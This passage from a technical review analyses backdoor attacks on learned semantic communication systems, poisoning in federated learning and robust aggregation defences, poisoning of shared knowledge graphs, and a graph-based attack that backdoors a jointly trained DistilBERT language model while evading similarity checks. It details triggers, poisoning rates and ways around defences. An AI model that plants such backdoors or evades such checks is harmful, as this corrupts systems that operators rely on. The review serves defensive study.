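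The failure at 1% does not reliably establish a minimum poisoning rate. Zhou and colleagues' follow-up reports that the attack performed well on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. The pixel patch tested by Wan and colleagues also worked at 1%, perhaps partly because they poisoned every training batch.

Poisoning more of the training data makes the attack somewhat easier to notice, because the model reconstructs clean images less accurately. On CIFAR-10, the PSNR of clean images fell from 27.0 dB with 1% of the data poisoned to 26.6 dB with 10% and 24.6 dB with 40%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller amount of clean data left for normal training.

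A person who looks at the sender's picture can see the BASS square. The follow-up method, iterative hidden trigger generation (IHTG), replaces it with a faint pattern that changes no pixel by more than 2% of the brightness range on MNIST, or 4% on CIFAR-10. Unlike label attacks, attacks on the reconstructed picture need the same target picture to appear many times in the training set, so an operator could remove most of the poison by deleting duplicates. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues add slightly different noise to each copy, which makes the copies less alike than the closest pair of honest pictures.

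The noise that worked best in the experiments changes very dark and very bright pixels less, and leaves pure black or white ones unchanged, so that pixel values stay valid. Most of a handwritten digit is pure black, so copies of a digit would stay much more alike than copies of a photograph.

SemBugger uses the strength of a trigger as a selector. A neural network generates a faint pattern for each picture. At a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its full strength, the pattern makes the receiver show one of four different pictures. A single backdoor can therefore serve several purposes, or give different false images to different users. Its training loss is

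$$L=\lambda_a L_a+\lambda_b L_b+\lambda_p L_p+\lambda_c L_c$$

where the $\lambda$ values are weights. $L_b$ is the ordinary error on honest pictures, and $L_a$ adds up the distances between the triggered outputs and their four targets. $L_p$ penalises visible differences between a picture and its triggered version. $L_c$ pushes the encoder's features for triggered and honest pictures apart until they are at least a set distance from each other, which reduces the risk of ghostly blends. Yang and colleagues credit this separation, together with the term for honest pictures, for the small loss of quality.

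CIFAR-10 pictures with the full-strength SemBugger trigger had a structural similarity of 95.25% to the originals, compared with 80.52% for BASS and 95.98% for IHTG. The SemBugger trigger covers the whole picture, so part of it is enough to activate the backdoor. On MNIST at 25 dB, the attack still succeeded 91.10% of the time with a random crop containing one-sixteenth of the trigger.

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They attacked five architectures:

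- Standard JSCC
- JSCC-f, which uses feedback from the receiver
- JSCC-q, which limits the transmitted signal to a fixed set of values
- SCAN, which adapts its compression to the picture and the channel
- SemCC, which learns similar features for clean and noisy versions of a picture

The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and five categories of ImageNet, with 40,000 training pictures from each and a poisoning rate of 20%. That rate understates the share of poisoned examples, because the published algorithm makes four poisoned copies of each selected picture, one for each strength. The 8,000 selected pictures yield 32,000 poisoned examples alongside 40,000 clean ones, or 44% of the total.

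The table shows their results averaged over the twenty combinations of architecture and dataset. Quality loss is the drop in PSNR on clean pictures compared with an unattacked system.

| Attack | Success, 25 dB | Quality loss, 25 dB | Success, 5 dB | Quality loss, 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 label attack, adapted to pictures | 89.3% | 4.0 dB | 76.3% | 6.3 dB |
| BASS | 94.7% | 3.9 dB | 88.3% | 3.8 dB |
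| IHTG | 94.4% | 2.9 dB | 88.8% | 3.7 dB |
| SemBugger | 99.95% | 1.4 dB | 96.1% | 1.5 dB |

SemBugger's success rate was above 99.9% in every combination at 25 dB, and between 94.08% and 98.00% at 5 dB. Yang and colleagues give its average quality loss at 25 dB as 1.19 dB, but the twenty values in their results average 1.37 dB. Either figure means roughly a third more squared error on honest pictures, which would have little effect on a classifier's accuracy. On MNIST at 5 dB, the attack reduced accuracy on honest digits by between 0.25 and 0.71 percentage points, depending on the architecture.

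### Triggers that are already in the scene or the channel

BASS and SemBugger work only if someone alters the picture before the encoder processes it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that malicious software or hardware in the sender's pre-processing could do this. An attacker with that much access could often replace the whole picture, although a faint trigger would be harder to spot on the sender's device.

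CSBA needs no added mark because its trigger is a particular kind of object in the transmitted image. The attacked system removes that object from the rebuilt image and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. In the objective above, the target $t$ is no longer fixed and becomes the image $s$ without the object. This makes CSBA the most believable of the four designs, because the background, light and viewpoint all match what the receiver expects. *CSBA* reports that the attack was effective and stealthy across various channel conditions and attack ratios. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues included it in their comparisons, so its results can't be compared directly with those in the table.

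An average quality score could easily fail to reveal such an attack. Suppose a normal rebuilt picture has a PSNR of 30 dB, and the missing object covers 1% of the pixels, where the typical error is half the brightness range. The picture's PSNR drops to about 24.6 dB. But if only one test picture in fifty contains the object, the average over the test set falls by only 0.1 dB, far less than the loss that SemBugger causes. Comparing the objects in the sent and received pictures would reveal the attack if the test set includes the right kind of object. The attacker also has little control over timing, since the backdoor activates whenever the object appears.

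CT-BA uses the state of the radio channel as its trigger, without changing the picture. Wan and colleagues built two versions. In one, the trigger is a high noise level, which can arise naturally or come from a jammer. In the other, it is a type of fading, the random rise and fall of a signal as it reaches the receiver by several paths. A drone could activate this version by flying into a dense city.

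The main tests used a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to the others. The honest task ran at 15 dB and the noise trigger at −15 dB. The backdoor succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at three levels of compression. On ImageNet, its success rates were 99.82%, 99.76% and 99.24%, although the paper's text gives 100% for all cases.

At −15 dB the noise has about 32 times the power of the signal, so very little of the sender's picture can get through. The decoder only has to detect that the channel is bad and then output a picture stored in its own parameters. The results support this reading. On CIFAR-10, with one symbol for every four image values, the decoder reconstructed the attacker's picture at 57.0 dB over the bad channel and honest pictures at 46.7 dB over the good one. When Wan and colleagues fed the decoder pure noise, it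 still produced the attacker's image. An honest system on such a channel would show an obviously ruined picture, which might prompt a person to wait or slow down, but the backdoored system shows a convincing image.

The noise trigger also worked on four other systems with CIFAR-10, succeeding every time on each:

- BDJSCC, an early design based on convolutional networks
- ADJSCC, which adjusts to the signal-to-noise ratio
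- JSCCOFDM, which divides the signal among many frequencies, as 4G and 5G do
- VIT-MIMO, which uses several antennas

Some of these systems correct the signal before decoding it, for instance by compensating for echoes, and the backdoor still worked after those corrections. It also worked after the model was compressed, as is done to fit models onto small devices. With up to 40% of the weights removed and the rest rounded to eight bits, the attack's success rate on ImageNet stayed close to 100%.

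Fading triggers succeeded between 99.66% and 99.93% of the time on CIFAR-10, but they were easier to detect than Wan and colleagues suggest. The paper describes the quality of images reconstructed without the trigger as close to that of the unattacked model, but in its results the quality was 3.4 to 5.9 dB lower. A 5.9 dB drop means nearly four times the squared error. Classification accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a buyer who checked only labels would miss the loss in image quality. To detect it, the buyer would need a clean model for comparison.

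A channel trigger is also hard to limit to chosen pictures or users. While the channel condition lasts, the backdoor replaces every picture, and it may do the same for other users whose channels are similar. Wan and colleagues list this as an open problem for the attacker. It also helps testers, who could set off the backdoor before deployment by trying a range of noise levels and fading types.

### What counts as a success

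Wan and colleagues classify the rebuilt image and count a success when the classifier assigns the attacker's label. As printed, their formula counts cases where two labels differ, which would turn every accuracy into an error rate. This is almost certainly a typo, since clean images score about 95% on CIFAR-10 and look right. They also report the PSNR between the output and the attacker's image, so their main finding does not depend on the classifier.

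The rule for SemBugger matters more, because the results tables include no direct measure of how close the outputs came to their targets. The printed threshold, $\tau=\mu-3\sigma$, is three standard deviations below the mean similarity of honest outputs to the target, so nearly all honest outputs would pass. The share is 99.87% for a normal distribution and at least 90% for any distribution, by Cantelli's inequality.

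The experiments cannot have used this rule as printed. Yang and colleagues report a success rate of zero for every unattacked system, but the printed rule would give at least 90%. Their low success rates at 5% poisoning also suggest this, because a failed attack normally leaves roughly the correct picture, which the printed rule would count as a success.

Reading the minus as a plus, as suggested earlier, does not fully explain the results either. About 0.13% of honest outputs (13 of 10,000 test pictures) would then pass by chance for each target, but the published rate is 0.00% in all forty tests of unattacked systems. Those zeros may be assumed rather than measured, because Yang and colleagues assume in their analysis of a smoothing defence that an honest picture never counts as a successful attack.

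Even the corrected rule is easy to satisfy. If honest outputs had a mean similarity of 0.10 to the target and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold would be 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical. A blurred or blended image could reach that. Yang and colleagues published the work in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2026, after peer review. They describe "high attack efficacy" in the journal abstract but give neither a threshold nor a success rate there, so the abstract doesn't show which rule they applied.

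The published numbers also contain some odd patterns. Between 25 dB and 5 dB, the PSNR of the unattacked system falls by a whole number of decibels in all twenty combinations, for example from 38.76 to 23.76 for JSCC-f on MNIST. Two separate measurements would match in both decimal places about one time in a hundred, so chance cannot plausibly explain twenty matches out of twenty. SemBugger's success rates at 25 dB rise by exactly 0.01 percentage points from each architecture to the next, in the same order on all four datasets. The overall rates do not always match the rates for individual targets either. For JSCC-f on CIFAR-10, the four targets average 99.84%, but the overall figure is 99.92%.

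Neither regular pattern has an obvious physical cause. The figures for poor channels quoted earlier, including the 15 dB loss of image quality on MNIST, come from the same tables and share this weakness. The results still make it plausible that one trigger at different strengths can select different outputs. But someone would need to reproduce them before engineers relied on the exact success rates, the size of SemBugger's lead over the other attacks, or the effect of a weaker signal.

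### Who could plant such a backdoor

CT-BA and SemBugger mainly describe a dishonest supplier. The CT-BA trigger is in the simulated channel, which is part of the training code. During training, the code sends some signals through the trigger channel and replaces their targets with the attacker's picture. A user who uploads photographs controls neither step. Wan and colleagues warn that the backdoor might fade in federated learning because the server repeatedly averages the attacker's contribution with honest ones.

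SemBugger's attacker knows the architecture, parameters, loss function and training data, and trains the trigger generator together with the communication system. Yang and colleagues chose this strong attacker partly to give their defence a hard test, which is reasonable.

BASS comes closer to ordinary data poisoning. Yang and colleagues group it with attacks by a supplier, but in the follow-up Zhou and colleagues state that their attacker cannot alter the model's parameters directly. The attacker can change two datasets: the pictures the sender encodes and the pictures the receiver should rebuild. IHTG also requires knowledge of the system's design and enough training data to build a clean copy of the model.

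The need for two datasets is a bigger obstacle than it may appear, because in most reconstruction training the input picture is also the target. If a user uploads a photograph with a white square in the corner, the model learns to reproduce the photograph with the square. To plant the backdoor, the attacker has to make the target differ from the input. BASS assumes that this is possible because the sender holds one dataset and the receiver holds the other. Zhou and colleagues themselves propose preventing this by keeping both datasets at the sender during training.

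An operator who generates each target directly from the uploaded picture should therefore be much harder to attack in this way, at least through uploads alone. This is an inference from how the training works, which the experiments on BASS, CT-BA and SemBugger do not test. Generating targets this way protects only the picture. If users also upload labels, an attacker can still pair a marked picture with a false label, as in the experiment by Wei and colleagues.

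## Poisoning through collaborative training, and robust aggregation

An operator who receives users' pictures can inspect them and build the training targets from them. Federated learning removes both safeguards, because participants keep their pictures and send only changes to the model. A malicious participant chooses its own data, labels and loss, and can also alter the update before sending it. It could even run the training code for CT-BA or SemBugger on its own device, although the server would then combine its update with everyone else's.

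### One round of federated averaging

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, set out the usual procedure:

1. The server sends the current parameters $w$ to all $K$ participants.
2. Participant $k$ trains the model on its own data for several steps and arrives at parameters $w_k$.
3. The participant sends back the update $\Delta_k = w_k - w$.
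4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to $w$ and starts the next round.

The average usually gives more weight to participants with more data:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples that participant $k$ reports, and $n$ is the total. The server never receives the examples, so it cannot count them, and an attacker can lie about how many it has. If nine honest participants hold 1,000 pictures each and a tenth participant claims to hold 9,000, that participant's update gets half the weight in the average.

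Equal weights prevent that trick, but not a more basic one. Take a single parameter and ten participants with equal weight, of whom nine send +0.1 and one sends −5. The mean is

$$\frac{9(0.1) - 5}{10} = -0.41$$

so one participant has reversed the direction of training. The median, which is the middle value once the updates are in order, is still 0.1. In this case it removes the attack completely.

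The median works here because the honest participants agree exactly and the attacker is far away from them. Suppose instead that seven honest participants send −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.1, and that three attackers each send −0.1. One honest participant also sent −0.1, so no threshold could reject the attackers without rejecting that participant too. The mean of all ten updates falls to 0.04, which slows training but keeps its direction. The median falls to −0.05, which reverses it. The median depends on how many values lie on each side of it, so when the honest values are widely spread, three extra low values are enough to move it.

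The A Little Is Enough (ALIE) attack exploits this weakness. As Li and colleagues explain, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates for each parameter, then send a value such as $\mu - z\sigma$, with $z$ small enough that the value blends in with the honest ones. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.2, so the attackers used $z = 1$.

### What a malicious participant can send

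A malicious participant can poison the data, by changing its training examples and then training normally, or poison the model, by writing the update directly. Model poisoning is much more destructive when the aim is general damage. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 20 participants, five of them malicious, and gave them all similar data. With plain averaging, accuracy was 80.19% without an attack and 69.45% when the attackers flipped their labels. When the attackers instead added noise to their updates, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories.

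Poisoned data can still plant a backdoor, as Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* with a shared model that predicts engine failures. With plain averaging, the backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time, with no statistically significant change in accuracy on clean data. Poisoned data can also have correct labels. *Clean label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT* describes a participant who slightly alters such pictures when the model is about to converge, and reports a high chance of success with 1% of the data poisoned.

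An attacker who can write updates directly might try to replace the whole model in one round. To make the new parameters equal a chosen set $w^*$, attacker $a$ sends

$$\Delta_a = K(w^* - w) - \sum_{k \ne a}\Delta_k$$

The factor $K$ cancels the division by $K$ in the average. Honest updates are small late in training, so the attacker can ignore their sum and still come close to the intended result. But with 100 participants, the malicious update has to be about 100 times as long as the change it produces, so a simple limit on the length of updates would stop it.

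A patient attacker sends small updates over many rounds. Whether they accumulate depends on how strongly honest training pushes back. Suppose honest updates return a parameter towards 0 by a fraction $r$ of its current value each round, while an attacker with a tenth of the weight pushes it by +0.05. The parameter settles where the two effects balance:

$$0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.9\,r\,w, \qquad w = \frac{0.005}{0.9\,r}$$

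If $r$ is 0.1, the parameter never exceeds 0.056, and the shift halves about every seven rounds once the attacker leaves. If $r$ is 0.001, the parameter reaches about 0.48 after 100 rounds and then takes about 700 rounds to halve. A backdoor is closer to the second case, because honest participants' pictures rarely contain the trigger.

An attacker can also alternate between honest and malicious updates. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that this earns the attacker a better trust score and makes the number of malicious updates vary from round to round, which disrupts defences that assume a fixed number.

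Several attackers can divide a trigger among themselves. With the nine-pixel plus sign from the 2022 experiment on handwritten digits, for example, three participants could each train on three of the pixels, and the attacker would later show the receiver all nine. Each participant then teaches the model a weaker association, which should leave less trace in its update. Mitra and colleagues trace this method to 2020 work by Xie and colleagues, and cite a 2025 method by Lyu and colleagues in which the attackers learn their triggers jointly. The backdoors that Wan, Yang and Zhou built for semantic communication all use a whole trigger from one attacker, so they don't show how well fragments would survive compression and noise.

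### Why honest differences hide an attacker

Suppose two of ten roadside cameras are in the mountains, only those two record snow, and a certain parameter must rise for the model to handle snow better. Those two cameras send +1 for the parameter and the other eight send 0. The model gradually learns about snow if the server uses the mean, which is 0.2, but never does if the server uses the median, which is 0. A server that receives only these numbers can't distinguish this case from one in which two attackers send +1 to plant a backdoor.

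This problem can make a defence harmful even when nobody attacks. In 2023, Li and colleagues gave 20 participants very different mixtures of CIFAR-10 categories, with some categories missing from each participant's data. They used FedSGD, in which each participant sends the gradient from a single batch of pictures in each round. With no attackers, plain averaging reached 81.15% accuracy and the median reached 10%.

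The number of parameters also matters. If honest updates typically differ from their average by 0.001 in each of a million parameters, their total distance from it is $\sqrt{10^6}\times 0.001 = 1$. An attacker could stay at that distance while changing only one parameter, which would move 1,000 times as far as in an honest update. A rule that measures total distance would accept this update, but a median taken separately for each parameter would reject the extreme value. ALIE instead shifts every parameter slightly. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, likewise lists the number of parameters as a condition on which robust aggregation depends, along with the clustering of honest updates, the share of attackers and differences in data.

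### Rules for combining updates

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits how much a minority of updates can shift the result. The table shows the main rules applied to the earlier example, which has seven honest updates ranging from −0.2 to 0.4 and three malicious updates of −0.1.

| Rule | How the server combines the updates | Result | What the server has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
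| Mean | Averages all of them | 0.04 | Nothing |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | −0.05 | That attackers are a minority |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the three highest and three lowest values, then averages the rest | −0.025 | An upper limit on the number of attackers |
| Krum | Selects the single update closest to its neighbours | −0.1 | The number of attackers |
| Trust-based (FLTrust) | Compares each update with one computed from trusted data | 0.1, if the trusted update is 0.1 | A clean dataset |

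Krum gives each update a score, where $N_i$ is the set of the $K-M-2$ updates nearest to update $i$ and $M$ is the number of attackers:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i}\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j\rVert^2$$

The server keeps the update with the lowest score. In the example, it selects an attacker's update because the attackers send identical values, so each has several neighbours at distance zero. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it discards fewer honest ones.

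FLTrust has the server train on a small dataset of its own to produce a reference update $\Delta_0$. It then weights each participant by the agreement in direction, $t_i = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0))$, and rescales every update to the length of the reference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_i t_i}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

This gives the right answer in the example, but it also discards the two honest participants that sent negative values, and those might be the cameras in the snow.

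The median fails once attackers make up half of the group. Mitra and colleagues found that two colluders among four participants defeated the median and the trimmed mean, but not Krum. Krum's success probably depended on the colluders sending different updates. With four participants and one assumed attacker, Krum scores each update only by its distance from its nearest neighbour, so two identical malicious updates would have received the best possible score.

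Random selection can also make attackers at least half of a round's participants, even when they are a minority overall. Large systems often invite only some participants to each round. If 15 of 50 are malicious and the server draws 20 at random, attackers make up at least half of the draw in about 1.4% of rounds. Over 25 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is about 30%.

### Where the rules fail, and what they cost

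*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) tested the rules on CIFAR-10 with ten participants who held differing data, three of them malicious. The stealthy attack was a version of ALIE, the sign-flipping attackers reversed the signs of their honest updates, and the noise attackers sent large random values. The table gives the final model's accuracy.

| Rule | Stealthy attack | Sign-flipping | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
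| Mean | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

The median and Multi-Krum protect the model against large noise but make it worse under the stealthy attack, as in the worked example. The trimmed mean probably failed against noise because it removed fewer than three values from each end, leaving some of the noise.

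FedTether is Al-Masri's own rule. It measures how far each update lies from the median update, converts that distance into a score $z$ relative to the usual spread, and multiplies the participant's weight by

$$\gamma = e^{-\beta\max(0,\;z-\tau)}$$

With the fixed settings of $\tau = 3$ and $\beta = 2$, an update that scores 3 keeps its full weight and one that scores 5 keeps about 2%. When no update stands out, the rule is identical to plain averaging, so it does not reduce accuracy. Al-Masri calls the accuracy that other rules lose on honest but unusual data a "robustness tax".

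Under the stealthy attack, FedTether matches plain averaging because it also accepts the attackers' updates. The attacks were also not designed to evade FedTether. Al-Masri argues that an update inside the permitted zone can do only as much harm as an unusual honest participant. This is fair for one round and one attacker, but it gives little reassurance against a backdoor that builds up over hundreds of rounds. The paper leaves colluding attackers and those who adapt to the rule for future work.

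Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured how much each defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack, using 20 participants who each sent one gradient per round. They then had 10% or 60% of the participants attack with ALIE. These are the defences' accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | No attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.03% | 37.07% | 16.84% |
| Median | 62.13% | 31.89% | 16.46% |
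| Trimmed mean | 81.19% | 36.19% | 16.65% |
| Krum | 73.46% | 73.25% | 17.16% |
| FLTrust | 80.56% | 56.48% | 20.19% |
| EnCAgg | 81.57% | 81.01% | Above 80% |

When all participants are honest, using the median lowers performance by 20 percentage points, and Krum lowers it by nearly nine because it discards all but one participant's contribution. The trimmed mean lowers it by less than one point but provides almost no protection here.

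Plain averaging scored 68.1% with 30% stealthy attackers in one table but only 37.07% with 10% in the other, even though fewer attackers should do less damage. The difference is probably due to how much each participant trains before reporting. Li and colleagues tested ALIE against plain averaging on CIFAR-10, giving all participants similar data. Accuracy fell to 10% when participants sent single gradients, but was 78.10% when they trained for 50 steps first. They suggest that several local steps reduce the variation among honest updates, which makes ALIE's malicious updates harder to disguise. An operator could therefore weaken this attack by having participants train for more steps before reporting, at least when their data are similar.

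ALIE assumes that attackers know something about the honest updates. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) showed that attackers need neither this knowledge nor contact with each other. Each compromised device computes an honest update, then adds a push in the opposite direction. It sets the size of the push from how much the shared model changed in previous rounds, which every participant can observe. On MNIST, with 20% of devices compromised, accuracy dropped from 95.0% to 13.6% under plain averaging and from 93.3% to 14.1% under FLAME, a more recent defence that looks for clusters of suspicious updates. Simpler rules did better, with accuracy ending at 82.4% for the median, 82.1% for Multi-Krum and 88.1% for FLTrust.

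Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust where the server can obtain trusted data, and otherwise Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of participants are malicious. Multi-Krum suits groups with similar data, which most of their tests used. In Al-Masri's test with differing data and 30% stealthy attackers, Multi-Krum was the worst rule. It was also the worst with 50 participants, of whom the server drew 20 per round, reaching 22.5% compared with 61.2% for plain averaging. Roadside cameras, hospitals and factories are more like the setting with differing data.

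### A graph-based attack on language-model agents

Many defences look for updates that point in an unusual direction or lie unusually far from the rest. *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that tries to evade these defences by imitating how honest participants' parameters vary together. The attackers intercept the honest participants' models and build a graph that strongly links two parameters if they follow similar patterns across participants. A neural network called a graph autoencoder learns the structure of this graph and produces an altered version. The attackers convert this version back into model parameters and upload the result, keeping it within a set distance of the shared model.

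Over 20 rounds, six agents, two of them malicious, jointly trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, to sort news articles into four categories. The attackers wanted the model to classify business articles containing words such as "stock" and "profit" as sport. They kept the attack's success rate below 3% in the early rounds while they learned the honest agents' patterns, and it then rose to about 62%. The server's similarity threshold adjusted each round, but the malicious updates stayed above it throughout.

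The agents reached an accuracy of about 91% without an attack, and the shared model reached about 82% under attack. Cai and colleagues present the 82% as evidence that the attack preserves overall performance, but an operator who knew the original accuracy would notice the nine-point drop. The misclassified business articles could account for the whole drop, since business is one of the four categories.

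The published description is also incomplete. It is unclear how the attack produces that particular mistake, because the attackers' stated objective is to raise the shared model's overall error and nothing in the algorithm refers to business or sport. A graph with a node for each of DistilBERT's roughly 66 million parameters would have about $2\times10^{15}$ possible links, so the experiment must have used a small part of the model or a summary of it. Cai and colleagues tested only the similarity threshold, not the median, Krum or FLTrust.

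Encryption helps in this case, unlike in most poisoning attacks, because it would prevent the attackers from reading the honest models sent over the radio link. It would not affect the XFED attack, which does not need to intercept them.

### Trusted data and trusted participants

When honest participants differ widely, the server cannot identify malicious updates just by comparing updates with each other. It needs an outside reference, and every kind of reference has drawbacks.

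FLTrust requires a clean dataset on the server. Mouri and colleagues object that this breaks the basic principle of federated learning that the server holds no client data. The dataset also has to represent the participants' data. In their tests on customer purchases, making its mix of categories more uneven (from 0.1 to 0.7 on their bias scale) reduced accuracy from 73.91% to 61.9%. Most robust rules also weaken privacy, because the server must see each update separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that normally reveals only the sum of the updates, would hide the values that a median or Krum has to compare.

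EnCAgg needs at least two participants whom the server knows to be honest. It reduces all the gradients to the two dimensions in which they vary most, groups those that lie close together, and uses the known participants to decide which group is honest and how wide it should be. A small generator then adds artificial points at the edge of the honest group to link it to honest participants who had appeared to be outliers. These steps let EnCAgg work when 60% of participants are malicious, while rules that trust the majority fail. The method needs no trusted data, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues say, but trusted participants are a similar requirement. An attacker who took over one of them could influence which gradients the server treats as honest.

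Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Semantic Communication for Vehicular Networks*, apply the idea of a trusted dataset to semantic encoders and decoders. Instead of comparing updates, the server tests what they do:

1. The server collects evaluation pictures from the internet, or generates them, to resemble the vehicles' own data.
2. After each round, it applies every vehicle's gradients to produce that vehicle's version of the model.
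3. It sends the evaluation pictures through each version and measures how closely the rebuilt pictures match the originals, using SSIM.
4. It clusters the scores, excludes the suspicious group, and gives the remaining vehicles weight according to their scores.

A vehicle with unusual but honest data should pass this test as long as its model still reconstructs images well. The simulations used 10 vehicles for MNIST and 20 for Fashion-MNIST. When half of the vehicles sent noisy gradients on MNIST, plain averaging gave an SSIM of 0.117 and the framework gave 0.813. When the attackers instead tried to make the model misrepresent particular categories, plain averaging gave 0.758 and the framework again gave 0.813. The framework's scores are the same for both attacks at every share of attackers, which would make sense if it excluded every poisoned gradient in every run.

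The result is strong, but Pan and colleagues compare this part of their system only with plain averaging, which is a weak baseline, so the test does not show whether scoring beats the median, Krum or FLTrust. (They do compare Krum with a separate mechanism for managing vehicles' reputations.) The evaluation pictures are another weakness, because an outsider might be able to poison them if the server gathers them from the internet.

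Scoring on clean pictures would also probably miss a well-made backdoor, because the evaluation set doesn't contain the trigger. In the aircraft-engine experiment, the backdoor left clean accuracy statistically unchanged. The server would have to test for triggers separately, or combine scoring with a rule that examines the updates themselves. Even that may not be enough. Mitra and colleagues cite 2026 work by Foroughi and colleagues in which attackers poisoned only the few layers most important to a backdoor. The attack succeeded up to 97% of the time and got past Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLAME.

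### DPAD-MUSC: training a detector against simulated attackers

Fixed rules tend to fail against attacks their designers did not consider. Peng, Xing and colleagues (2024) address this in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Based Data Poisoning Attacks Defense* for multi-user semantic communication, where many devices jointly build one semantic decoder without sharing their data. Their framework, DPAD-MUSC, treats attack and defence as a game.

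The attacking side uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to search for the strategy that does the most damage while avoiding detection for each type of data poisoning. A conditional generative adversarial network then creates poisoned samples that follow this strategy. Its generator learns to produce samples that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and it can produce a requested type of output. The defending side trains a detector on the poisoned samples, so that the detector is trained on difficult attacks before deployment. The system then excludes any data the detector flags when it trains the decoder.

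Peng and colleagues report that the learned strategies reduced accuracy more and evaded detection more often, and that their detector led to higher classification accuracy than five leading methods on three image datasets with a noisy channel. The paper's abstract does not include accuracy figures, the share of malicious devices or the names of the competing methods, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. It also does not specify where the detector runs. The abstract describes a server without access to the devices' data, but to exclude poisoned samples, the detector would have to examine either that data or the encoded features the devices transmit. If it runs on the devices, a malicious participant could switch it off.

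An advantage over a fixed threshold is that the operator can add new attacks to the simulation as they appear and retrain the detector. But the detector is trained only on the strategies that the simulation explores. The tests included ordinary channel noise but did not use noise as a trigger, so the results do not establish that the detector would recognise a participant who trains the decoder to misbehave only when the signal is poor.

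## False entries in shared knowledge bases

Robust aggregation protects a model's parameters, but many semantic systems also depend on a shared knowledge base, which an attacker can corrupt without changing the parameters. The knowledge base is often a knowledge graph, which records facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (valve A, feeds, tank 3).

### How a shared graph shortens a message

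Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Communication with Probability Graph*, describe a base station that extracts triples from many sample texts and counts how often each relation links each pair of things. It sends the resulting graph to the user once, before communication begins. If a later message contains the most frequent relation for a pair, the base station sends only the subject and object, and the user's device fills in the relation from its own copy. When every element takes $R$ bits, a message of $M$ triples with $E$ relations omitted has a size of

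$$R(3M - E)$$

Omitting 60 relations reduces the size of 100 triples from $300R$ bits to $240R$, or by 20%. In further rounds, the base station can omit more relations by using those already omitted as clues, but this takes more computing.

In this scheme, poisoning both the base station's and the user's copies of the knowledge base wastes some capacity but does not corrupt the message. Suppose valve A "feeds" tank 3 in 90 sample texts and "drains" it in 10. An attacker adds 100 texts with "drains", which raises that relation's share from 10% to 55%. When the base station next reports that valve A feeds tank 3, "feeds" is no longer the most frequent relation, so the base station sends the whole triple and the user receives the correct message. If the attack changes only the user's copy, the base station omits "feeds" and the user's device wrongly restores "drains".

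This protection depends on the sender knowing the fact it omits. Other designs have the receiver infer things the sender never stated. In *Implicit Semantic-aware Communication Based on Hypergraph Reasoning*, Liao, Tu and colleagues (2026) use a graph in which one relation can join several things at once. They report up to 36.6% better accuracy in inferring implicit meaning than the best competing methods. Their design aims to handle noise and partly lost messages, but it still relies on the facts in the graph being true.

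### One false triple, from sensor to controller

Suppose a factory's graph contains the triple (valve A, feeds, tank 2), but the pipe leads to tank 3. A sensor unit detects that valve A has opened.

1. The encoder consults the graph to decide what is relevant. It selects the valve's state and the level of tank 2, and leaves out the level of tank 3.
2. The radio link carries "valve A is open" and "tank 2 is at 40%". Every bit arrives intact, so the error check passes.
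3. The decoder consults its own copy of the graph and infers that tank 2 is filling.
4. The controller watches tank 2 while tank 3 overflows.

The encoder and decoder use the same wrong meaning, so comparing their interpretations would not reveal the error. Zhang and colleagues make the same general point, that a small change to shared knowledge can silently bias both what the encoder sends and what the decoder fills in. Here the encoder has also left out the reading that would have exposed the mistake. The remaining clue is that tank 2 stays at 40%, which helps only if somebody has programmed the controller to check for a rise.

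### Poisoned training, false entries and drifting copies

A wrong inference like this can have three causes, which need different repairs.

| Cause | What is wrong | Would comparing the copies reveal it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| False triples used in training | The parameters of a model trained on the graph | No, if every device has the same model | Remove the triples and retrain |
| False entry consulted at run time | The entry itself | No, if every copy contains it | Correct the entry |
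| Copies that have drifted apart | The copies differ, perhaps without any attack | Yes | Synchronise the copies |

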